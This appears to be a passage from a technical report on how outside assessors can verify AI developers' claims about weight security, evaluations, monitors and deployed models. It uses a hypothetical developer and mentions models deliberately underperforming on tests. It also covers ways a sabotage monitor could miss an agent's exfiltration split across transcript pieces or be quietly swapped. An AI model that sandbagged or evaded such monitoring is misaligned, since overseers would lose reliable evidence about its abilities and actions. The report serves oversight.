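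They describe two remedies. A developer can secure its training machines as well as possible, encrypt the weights, and then destroy the unencrypted copies. Or it can train the model inside enclaves, so that the weights never exist unencrypted anywhere else. Training in enclaves provides much stronger evidence, but current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for training the largest models. In February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether confidential computing could cover the whole process of developing a model, but its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that it had chosen two other security projects by April.

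It is hard to verify that copies of the weights have been destroyed. An assessor can watch staff erase a disk but can't see whether somebody copied it the day before. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to use cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased its memory. In one approach, the assessor fills the memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then demands pieces of it back to check that it is still there. This could show that a known machine holds no copy, but it would not reveal a disk the assessor didn't know about.

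Searching for copies has similar limits. The assessor can look for files with the same hash as the weights, but a copy saved in a different format will have a different hash. File size is a useful clue, and records of large transfers may show where a copy went. A search that finds a copy disproves the claim, but one that finds nothing only makes it more believable.

### Larkfield's two-approval rule

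Suppose Larkfield finishes training its latest model on January 10 and starts using the keyserver on March 1. The assessor examines the period from March through May. The log contains 60 releases to staff, and the assessor compares each with its approvals:

- In 57 cases, two different people approved the request beforehand.
- In two cases, both signatures came from one manager, who had registered a second security key without giving up the first.
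- In one case, an engineer used an emergency override at night and got the second approval the next morning.

Larkfield's rule therefore worked as described in 95% of cases. The manager's two keys are a clear exception. The override is also an exception unless the published claim mentioned overrides. Larkfield fixes the registration problem, and every test request that should fail does.

The assessor then looks at who could read the weights before March. An automated backup account, created before the approval rule, still has standing access to the storage system. Since March 1 it has copied only encrypted files, which are useless without the key. But on each of the 50 nights from January 10 through February 28, it copied the unencrypted weights to a backup server. Any of that server's eight administrators could have read them without approval.

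Those copies would have made Larkfield's claim false even if all 60 releases had followed the rule. Larkfield can destroy them while the assessor watches, and the backup server's records may show whether anybody opened them. If an engineer also moved a copy to a test cluster in February and left no record, the assessor has no reliable way to find it.

The assessor can still support the narrower claim that from March through May the keyserver released the key to staff 60 times, that 57 of those releases followed the rule, and that Larkfield destroyed every earlier copy that it or the assessor found. For its next model, Larkfield could encrypt each snapshot as training produces it and keep the backup account away from the training machines. Unencrypted weights would then exist only in those machines' memory, so the assessor would have far fewer places to search.

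## Showing that an evaluation was run as reported

Larkfield also claims that every model goes through a fixed suite of evaluations before anyone uses it internally. As evidence, outsiders normally get a table of scores in a system card. Ansari examined three commercial AI evaluation services, including Amazon's and Google's, and found that none cryptographically signs its results. A reader therefore must rely on the developer's honesty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as providing "very little confidence" on their own.

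### How a score can mislead

A published score can give the wrong impression in at least five ways:

- The developer never ran the test.
- It ran the test on a different model.
- It ran the test several times, or on several versions of the model, and published the result it liked best.
- It made little effort to draw out what the model can do.
- It had already trained the model on the questions.

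*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one frontier developer tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published only the best result.

A developer can do this even with a single model, because models choose their words partly at random and scores vary from run to run. Suppose Larkfield allows internal use only if a model solves fewer than 40 of 200 hacking tasks, and its new model has a 23% chance of solving each one. The model will solve 46 on average, which is over the limit. But in about 14% of runs it will solve 39 or fewer by luck. If Larkfield runs the test ten times, it has about a 77% chance of getting at least one result under the limit. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, so real scores would vary somewhat less.)

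Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, which includes writing better prompts, providing tools and allowing more attempts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. Many reports give basic information about elicitation, but often not enough for a reader to judge whether a more tailored approach would have produced a different score.

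Developers often train on test questions by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Such leaks usually raise scores, but a dishonest developer would want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the risk that a developer that knows the questions could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only when it sees them.

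### Committing before the run

The simplest remedy is for Larkfield to publish hashes of the important details before it runs the test. These should cover:

- the questions and the scoring method
- the prompts, tools and number of attempts the model will get
- the limit of 40 tasks
- the model's weights
- the number of runs

Larkfield puts the hashes in its tamper-evident log, where the witnesses' signatures show when they were recorded. After the run, it shows the assessor the questions, settings and limit. If Larkfield has dropped the hardest questions or raised the limit to 50, the hashes won't match those in the log. This procedure takes almost no resources, and the weights can stay secret, since their hash is enough to identify them later.

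Zhang (*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, 2026) locked the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts under a SHA-256 hash before testing three frontier models on the physics of imaginary worlds. Including the judging scripts matters because AI models now do much of the scoring. Zhang found that an AI judge that was reliable in one imaginary world wasn't necessarily reliable in another, so a developer that could choose its judge after the run would have some influence over the score.

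*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar commitment for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The agency would put the approved hashes of its model, scoring rubric, prompt and software in a public log when it adopts the policy. An enclave would then have to prove that it had loaded exactly those versions.

Registering evaluation plans in advance is very rare in AI. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 0.0% of the records linked to a plan registered in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks developers to state beforehand which results would change their conclusions. They can do this publicly or tell a credible third party, which helps when the details are too sensitive to publish.

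A commitment doesn't show that Larkfield ran the test, or that the official run was the first. Larkfield could run the test privately until it got a lucky score, register its plan, and then repeat the lucky run by starting the software from the same random number. The assessor can prevent this by supplying that number after Larkfield has committed, so that the official run is a new attempt with the original 14% chance of scoring under the limit. Larkfield could also register ten slightly different versions of the model and reveal only the best, but the log would contain all ten registrations and the assessor could ask about the other nine.

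Researchers can commit even earlier, before the models they will test exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their full protocol and a rule for deciding which future models would count. The first to qualify was xAI's Grok 4.20, and five more followed. Because the researchers registered first, they couldn't have chosen a configuration to suit those models.

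An AI developer that commits to the questions months ahead has plenty of time to train its model on them. The assessor can instead write the questions and keep them secret, but then someone has to bring the secret questions and the developer's secret model together on one machine.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a secure enclave for this. Their design has three steps:

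1. **Prepare the model.** This step is optional. An enclave shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it needs less memory. The enclave then signs the hashes of the full and the shrunken versions, to show that one came from the other.
2. **Run the audit.** The assessor loads the questions and scoring code into a new enclave, and the developer loads the weights. Both sides encrypt what they send, so neither can read the other's material. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score. It signs a statement containing that score and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
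3. **Use the model.** People who use the model later get their answers from an enclave that checks its hash against the audited one.

If the hardware is sound, the second step rules out an invented score and links the reported score to a particular set of weights. Each audit also publishes one attestation when the enclave starts and another with the result. An assessor who insisted on seeing both could spot a run that started but had no published result.

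The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave it 500 prompts each from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a text summarization benchmark, and ToxicChat (which checks for toxic replies to users' messages).

The enclave couldn't use a graphics chip, so the model ran on an ordinary processor, and the cost reflects this:

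| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Using the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as using the processor alone. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but this matches the processor without the enclave.

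At these speeds, an evaluation that used 100 million tokens would take about 21 months in one such enclave and less than six days on the graphics chip. Most of the slowdown comes from the processor, though. Schnabl and colleagues expected about a fivefold overhead with a graphics chip that supports enclaves, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements on newer NVIDIA chips suggest that the overhead is lower than that.

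Shrinking the model is a more lasting problem. The signed score came from the shrunken Llama in the enclave, which answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on the graphics chip. If a developer shrank a model in the same way to test it for dangerous abilities, the result could be genuine and still make the full model look safer than it is.

### Double-blind evaluation

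Google and several partners have since used enclaves to test a commercial model whose weights are secret. They call the method double-blind evaluation, because the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that one side previously had to share its questions or weights with the other. Evaluators who sent their questions to a developer relied on contracts and the developer's promise not to log them.

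OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, first tried the method in a small 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and approved the code, and an enclave in Microsoft's cloud ran it.

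The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. But neither organization had put anything secret at risk, so the pilot fell short of the main goal, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

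The partners announced the first runs with real secrets on August 27, 2026, and described the method in a technical paper. The runs tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, went first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own secret prompts, meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore.

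PySyft, OpenMined's software, manages the process in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed measurement of its software and checks it.
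4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Each side uploads its material and code, and can black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a tool confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

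AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded its answers. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. That also makes selective reporting harder, because a developer that can't see how a run is going has no reason to abandon it. The technical paper demonstrates the method but doesn't include the model's scores, so the public can't use it to judge how safe the model is.

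In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues report three weaknesses in the setup. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed hidden, and the tool couldn't check it against the approved list, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds because each one needs a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

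These weaknesses matter more because Google also owned the cloud. The method assumes that the cloud provider won't work with the chip maker against its users, but here the provider was the company whose model AVERI was testing. The setup still protects against accidental leaks much better than a contract does, but an evaluator worried about deliberate cheating by Google would have to trust Google on all three points. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 pilot did, would reduce this dependence on Google.

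Larger models will be harder to test this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fit on one graphics chip, but the largest models would need many enclaves working together, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They see computing power as less of an obstacle than the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

They also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking abilities, because if a model altered its test environment, the measurement would no longer match and the run would stop. Detecting the change would require new measurements throughout the run, which ordinary attestation doesn't provide.

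### Running the tests again

An assessor can also check reported scores without any cryptography, by rerunning a sample of the developer's internal evaluations. Reruns would fit the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Suppose Larkfield's suite has 40 evaluations and the assessor reruns eight of them. The assessor should choose some at random, so that Larkfield can't predict which they will be, and include any that scored close to a limit, where a small distortion would have changed the outcome.

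Two honest testers can get different scores. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected, organizations only occasionally reported the same measurement, but when they did, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. One likely reason is that testers used different settings and didn't report them. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The assessor therefore needs Larkfield's exact prompts, tools and settings, and can use the hashes made before the original run to check that they are the right ones.

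Even with identical settings, a single rerun may be weak evidence about a reported score. Say Larkfield reported that its model solved 38 of the 200 hacking tasks, and the assessor's rerun gives 47. If the model has a 23% chance of solving each task, two honest runs will typically differ by about eight tasks, so a gap of nine is not unusual. The assessor could instead average ten runs. If the average were 46, with a margin of error of about four tasks, the model would very probably be over the limit of 40. This would show that the published score was misleading, but it wouldn't prove that Larkfield had picked its most favorable run, since an honest run could have scored 38 by chance.

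The assessor can also use a rerun to check whether Larkfield tried hard enough, by repeating the test with better prompts or more attempts. An attested run uses the setup the two sides approved, even if it is weak. The assessor can also test the model on new questions of similar difficulty. If it does much better or worse on the original questions than on the new ones, it may have been trained on the original questions.

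The main weakness of reruns is that they usually take place on Larkfield's systems, so Larkfield could supply a different model or record the new questions for later training. The methods therefore work best together:

| Problem | Hashes published first | Attested run with secret questions | Rerun by an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield never ran the test | No help | Rules out an invented score | Shows the real score, if the assessor picks that test |
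| It tested another model | Records which model it named | Identifies the model by its hash | Helps only if the assessor gets the right model |
| It published the best of many runs | Reveals extra registrations | Reveals extra runs, if the log includes them all | Gives a fairer average |
| It made little effort | Puts the settings on record | Puts the settings on record | Lets the assessor try harder |
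| It trained on the questions | No help | Prevents it, if the questions are new | Can reveal it, if the assessor adds new questions |

### Genuine results and safe models

A test may be genuine but measure the wrong thing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't do the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti's hypothetical alternative, a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help, would provide stronger evidence than a question-and-answer test. But an assessor can't use a signature or hash to determine which kind of test Larkfield should have used.

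The reassuring half of Righetti's argument also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model might do badly on purpose, because its developer trained it to or because it has learned to do so when it appears to be under test. Secret questions make it harder to train a model to fail particular items, but not to fail at hacking tasks in general. Both Attestable Audits and the double-blind runs scored only the model's answers, so neither would have detected deliberate failure. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare such testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. They want outside evaluators to examine a model's internal workings too, which might reveal harmful abilities that its answers don't. Interpreting those workings is still a research problem, so an assessor can't yet rule out deliberate underperformance.

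It is also hard to show that a result affected the decision to use a model. Larkfield's log can prove that the result came before the first internal session, but managers may have approved the model without reading the result. Committing to the limit in advance helps, especially if Larkfield also commits to what it will do when a model exceeds the limit. The assessor can then compare each result with what happened next. But if every model so far has stayed under its limits, the assessor has nothing to compare. The most useful record would be of a model that exceeded a limit, because the assessor could check whether Larkfield held it back.

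## Showing that the model tested is the model in use

A test result applies only to the exact weights tested. If Larkfield evaluates one set of weights in January and deploys another in February, the January scores don't show how the February model behaves. This is true even if the difference is small or unintended. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, train them a little further, and may send requests to smaller models when their machines are busy. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that outside evaluation results may no longer be valid once the developer has modified the model. Ansari lists lying about which model is in use as one of the threats from companies that run models.

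The same question applies to monitors. Suppose researchers find that Heron 4 catches 80% of simulated sabotage. That figure doesn't apply to a team whose sessions still go to Heron 3, and it may not hold for a compressed copy of Heron 4.

The assessor has to link particular outputs to particular weights. Comparing file hashes isn't enough, because Larkfield can show the assessor the tested weights on a disk while a different model answers requests. Attested hardware is the cheaper way to make the link if the assessor trusts the chip and whoever guards it. Otherwise, the assessor can ask for a mathematical proof of the calculation, have someone repeat it, or try to recognize the model from its answers.

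### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Checking a matrix product takes much less computation than calculating it, which helps make proofs of AI calculations practical.

Say a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The checker picks a column of random numbers, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two always match. In this example, the last number in *C* should be 50:

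```
A = 1  2      B = 5  6      C = 19  22
    3  4          7  8          43  51
```

With *r* = (3, 10), *Br* is (75, 101), so *A*(*Br*) is (277, 629). But *Cr* is (277, 639), so *C* must be wrong.

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, and the check takes 75 million. Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. A wrong *C* then passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For a prime close to 2<sup>64</sup>, that is about one in 18 billion billion.

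The checker in this example sees all three matrices. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer keep the weights secret. Real systems use more elaborate checks than this one, but a typical design works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, so that any two different sets of weights differ in a large share of places once encoded. It puts the encoded numbers in a Merkle tree and publishes the root as a commitment.
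2. It runs the model on a request and commits to the intermediate results in the same way.
3. It hashes these commitments to get the random numbers for the checks. It can't choose its results to suit the checks, because changing a result changes the random numbers.
4. It opens a few randomly chosen places in the trees and computes short answers to the checks. Random masks keep the answers from revealing the weights.
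5. Anyone with the published root, the request and the reply can test those answers.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype of such a system. Anthropic built it with outside researchers and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, and the computation needed for a proof depends mainly on the smaller number.

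Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Once the commitment is made, a single NVIDIA H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without a GPU or the weights.

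The only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). At full speed, FlashProve covers 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, but a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Anyone relying on a proof also has to trust the program that checks it. Claude helped build FlashProve, and because its choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the key security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It also wrote a slow checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

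The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantees. A bug in that program shouldn't let a false proof through, since a sound checker would reject it, but it could leak information about the weights.

### What one proof covers

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, describes FlashProve's coverage in detail. Under the default policy, a valid proof establishes that the developer has weights matching the commitment, and that an integer version of that model ranks a particular token as the most likely to follow a particular sequence of up to 1,024 tokens.

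By default, one proof covers one token of output. Most of the 110 tokens a second are ones the model reads. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the model's top choice.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is about 750 English words. That may be enough for a short question and answer, but many agent transcripts are far longer.

A proof needs exact numbers, but AI models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer version, which uses whole numbers and lookup tables. On two sets of text, that version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If Larkfield served the 16-bit model, some of its honest replies would fail the check. It could serve the integer version instead, but would then need to evaluate it.

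FlashProve also doesn't check the randomness in how models usually choose their words. It can't detect that someone has cut a reply short either, because the remaining part passes as a shorter reply.

A provider can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a provider could depart from what it advertised, including using different hidden instructions and reducing reasoning effort. A commitment to the weights alone would still be valid after either change.

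The commitment is useful to an assessor only if it belongs to the model that was tested. Otherwise, Larkfield could commit to an untested model and every later proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the assessor can request proofs for some of the evaluation answers and, later, for some answers from ordinary use. If both sets match the same commitment, the evaluation results apply to the weights in use, at least for the answers checked.

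### Earlier and competing systems

Researchers have worked on such proofs for several years. One reason, described in *zkGPT* by Qu, Sun and colleagues, is the worry that providers might secretly use smaller models to save money. Their 2025 system took about 22 seconds on a processor to produce a proof for GPT-2. A 2024 system, zkLLM, produced proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

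*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes both as partial, because zkGPT covered a single token and zkLLM only certain components of the calculation. It presents its system, also called DeepProve, as the first to prove all the generated tokens efficiently. The system proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the maximum to 1,855 tokens a minute.

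Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. It can handle 16,384 tokens, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now the system is meant for models with public weights.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving speed | Time to check |
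|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Every token of a reply | 86 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | By default, the next token after a sequence of up to 1,024 | About 110 tokens a second, mostly tokens read | About 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Every token of a reply, with its random choices and ending | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

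FlashProve's limits on length and sampling therefore don't seem fundamental, but no system in the table offers Sable's coverage while keeping the weights secret at FlashProve's scale.

Song's design tries to avoid the integer version. The developer commits to the weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule it uses, then serves the model normally. Afterward it proves that a random sample of the steps was computed correctly, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computing and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The technique is also at an early stage, since a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with fewer samples.

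*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses sampling, putting a record of the calculation in a Merkle tree and opening only randomly chosen parts of it. For models including Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a model with 70 billion weights by proving a sample of its layers, but it didn't hide the weights. Its prototype also generates its own setup parameters, and whoever generates such parameters may know a secret that undermines the proofs, so an assessor couldn't accept parameters that Larkfield had generated. FlashProve avoids this problem by relying on hash functions instead.

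### The cost of proving one request in a thousand

Proving every request wouldn't be practical for a developer because it would take 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to GPU time, if one proof covers a request.

Under FlashProve's default policy, each proof covers only one token, so checking every token of a 300-token reply this strictly would take 300 proofs. For the same money, the developer could then check only one request in 300,000. The looser policy covers the whole reply in a single proof, so the original figure of one request in 1,000 still applies.

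Song also notes that the multiple compares proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. Reading takes less GPU time per token than writing, because the model can process many input tokens at once. For requests with long replies, a single proof would therefore add less than 7% to the total.

Proving requests one at a time would take much more GPU time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 111 tokens a second for 24 requests together but 17 for one alone. At the slower speed, the extra GPU time would rise to roughly 45–61%. FlashProve produces its proofs after the replies, so a developer can wait until it has 24 requests to prove. The assessor should choose requests only after the developer has logged the replies. Otherwise the developer could use the tested model for the chosen requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

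### Repeating the calculation

Someone who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the result with the original. Rerunning one request in a thousand takes about 0.1% more GPU time, and the developer doesn't need an integer version of the model.

The difficulty is that two runs of the same model may not match, even when the developer is honest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its top-ranked token. Rounding is one cause. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the 4s first gives 1,010. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so when two tokens have nearly equal scores, either can rank first.

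One different token can change the rest of a reply, so comparing two finished texts is a poor test. The checker can instead feed the recorded reply back into the model and check each token against the model's prediction from the recorded tokens before it. A difference with an innocent cause then affects only one position.

The checker still has to decide how much disagreement to accept. Solberg found that an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original agreed on the top token at 86.3% of positions. A checker using one to verify the other would have to accept disagreement at nearly 14% of positions, and a slightly altered model could easily go undetected. Using the same arithmetic as the developer should greatly reduce this disagreement.

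Comparing numbers inside the model is a sharper test than comparing tokens. Song did this for five models as part of designing the proof system. None of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculation exceeded the allowed rounding error. If the blocks were independent, the false alarm rate would very probably be below two in a million. When Song lowered the precision of all the matrix multiplications, blocks accounting for 68% of the model's computation exceeded the limits. These error rates apply to individual blocks, but they suggest that rounding noise is easy to distinguish from a real change in precision.

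TOPLOC, a method from 2025, uses a similar idea. The developer saves compact hashes of features of the model's internal values, and a checker with the weights can later test whether those features are close enough to the ones it computes itself. Song points out that TOPLOC and a related method, DiFR, need the weights, the full input and the random seed, none of which an ordinary customer of a closed model can get. An assessor might get them under a confidentiality agreement, or might have to do the check on the developer's premises.

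Two parties can also run the same calculation and have a referee settle any dispute. If their final results differ, the referee compares their results at the halfway point, then keeps halving the search until it finds the first step where they disagree. This takes about 30 rounds for a billion steps, and the referee has to repeat only the disputed step. Verde, a system of this type, needs at least one honest party with a copy of the model. The calculation also has to be exactly repeatable, because otherwise rounding differences would make honest parties' results differ.

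### Recognizing a model from its answers

An assessor without access to the weights can compare answers statistically. While evaluating the model, the assessor sends it the same set of questions many times and records how often each answer comes up. Later, the assessor sends the same questions to the model in use and checks whether these frequencies have changed.

Suppose the tested model names Paris 30% of the time when asked for a random city, and a replacement model names it 40% of the time. If the replacement answers every request, the assessor needs about 240 queries to detect it with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing it. If it answers only a tenth of requests, the overall frequency rises from 30% to 31%, and the same error rates require about 23,000 queries. A good fingerprint would combine many questions and need fewer queries, but it would still need about 100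 times as many if the share of substituted requests were ten times smaller. Song also warns that low rates of substitution are undetectable from visible text alone.

The developer might also recognize the questions and send them to the old model. This would be harder if the provider couldn't read its inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses existing privacy protections to verify inference, combining secure multiparty computation with fingerprints of the model's raw token scores. On Llama-2-7B, one of its methods is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system it was compared with, but doesn't offer the same guarantees.

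Fingerprints are therefore most useful for detecting that the whole model has been replaced, especially by accident. Collecting them takes few resources, and the assessor can do it through a public service without the developer's help.

### Checking Heron 4's scores

The monitor, Heron 4, needs its own commitment because its weights are separate from those of Larkfield's main models. If it gives its score as a single token, such as a number from 0 to 999, one FlashProve proof under the default policy covers the entire output.

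Suppose the assessor chooses 10,000 of the month's 10 million sessions, and Heron 4 takes as much computation to prove as Maverick. If each transcript fit into 1,024 tokens, proving them in batches would take about 26 hours on one H100. The proofs would take up about 190 GB. Unlike receipts from an enclave, they would be sound even if Larkfield had extracted a key from one of its processors.

Most agent transcripts wouldn't fit, though. Larkfield could divide a 50,000-token transcript into about 50 pieces and score each separately, and two H100s running all month could handle the proofs. But Heron 4 would then miss anything that looks suspicious only when the pieces are read together, such as an agent copying a file in one and sending it out of the company in another.

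The choice of score also affects what a proof reveals. Heron 3 and Heron 4 probably agree that nearly all sessions are harmless. If they reported only "flag" or "no flag", Larkfield could score a session with Heron 3 and still prove that Heron 4 gives it no flag, because a proof shows the result of a calculation but not which machine did it or when. With a scale from 0 to 999, the two monitors would agree less often, so a swap would be easier to spot.

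For now, rerunning Heron 4 is probably more practical. Larkfield can give the assessor a protected copy of the weights, the 10,000 transcripts and their recorded scores. The assessor should compare the scores as well as the flags, because rounding can move a score from 799 to 801 and change the flag when the threshold is 800. If rerunning the same model gives a noticeably different score in one case per thousand, the assessor should expect about ten mismatches. If 2% of sessions went to Heron 3 instead, there could be up to 200 more, all from the same team.

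Both methods, like an enclave's receipts, start from the transcript that Larkfield supplies. If an agent runs 40 commands but the logging software records only 39, a proof and a rerun will both confirm Heron 4's score for the incomplete transcript.

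## Sampled inspections and live tests

A program can check some of Larkfield's claims for all 10 million sessions a month, such as quickly confirming that every session in the log has a score from Heron 4. Other checks, such as rerunning the monitor or comparing a transcript with what the agent did, take too much computing power or human time to repeat 10 million times. For these, the assessor can examine a random sample and calculate how strongly a clean result supports the claim.

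### How many sessions to check

Suppose Heron 4 skips some sessions when it is overloaded, and a bug then records a score of zero for them. The log looks complete, but an assessor who reruns Heron 4 on one of these sessions will get a different score. If a share *p* of sessions have failed in this way, the chance that a randomly chosen session is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* sessions in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

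1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If monitoring fails on 0.1% of Larkfield's sessions, 10,000 sessions a month go unmonitored. A sample of 100 sessions has a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires a sample of 2,995 sessions.

When *p* is small, a 95% chance of finding a failure takes a sample of about 3/*p*. This is because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> is then close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718, and *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. For a failure rate of 1%, this approximation gives 300 and the exact formula gives 299.

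The rule also works in reverse. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If the complication hasn't happened in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If all 2,995 sampled sessions are sound, the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the month's sessions failed, which could still mean as many as 10,000 failures.

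The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small. The same 2,995 sessions would be enough if Larkfield ran 10 billion a month. For a small population of *N* items, of which *D* have failed, the exact chance of finding a failure is

1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

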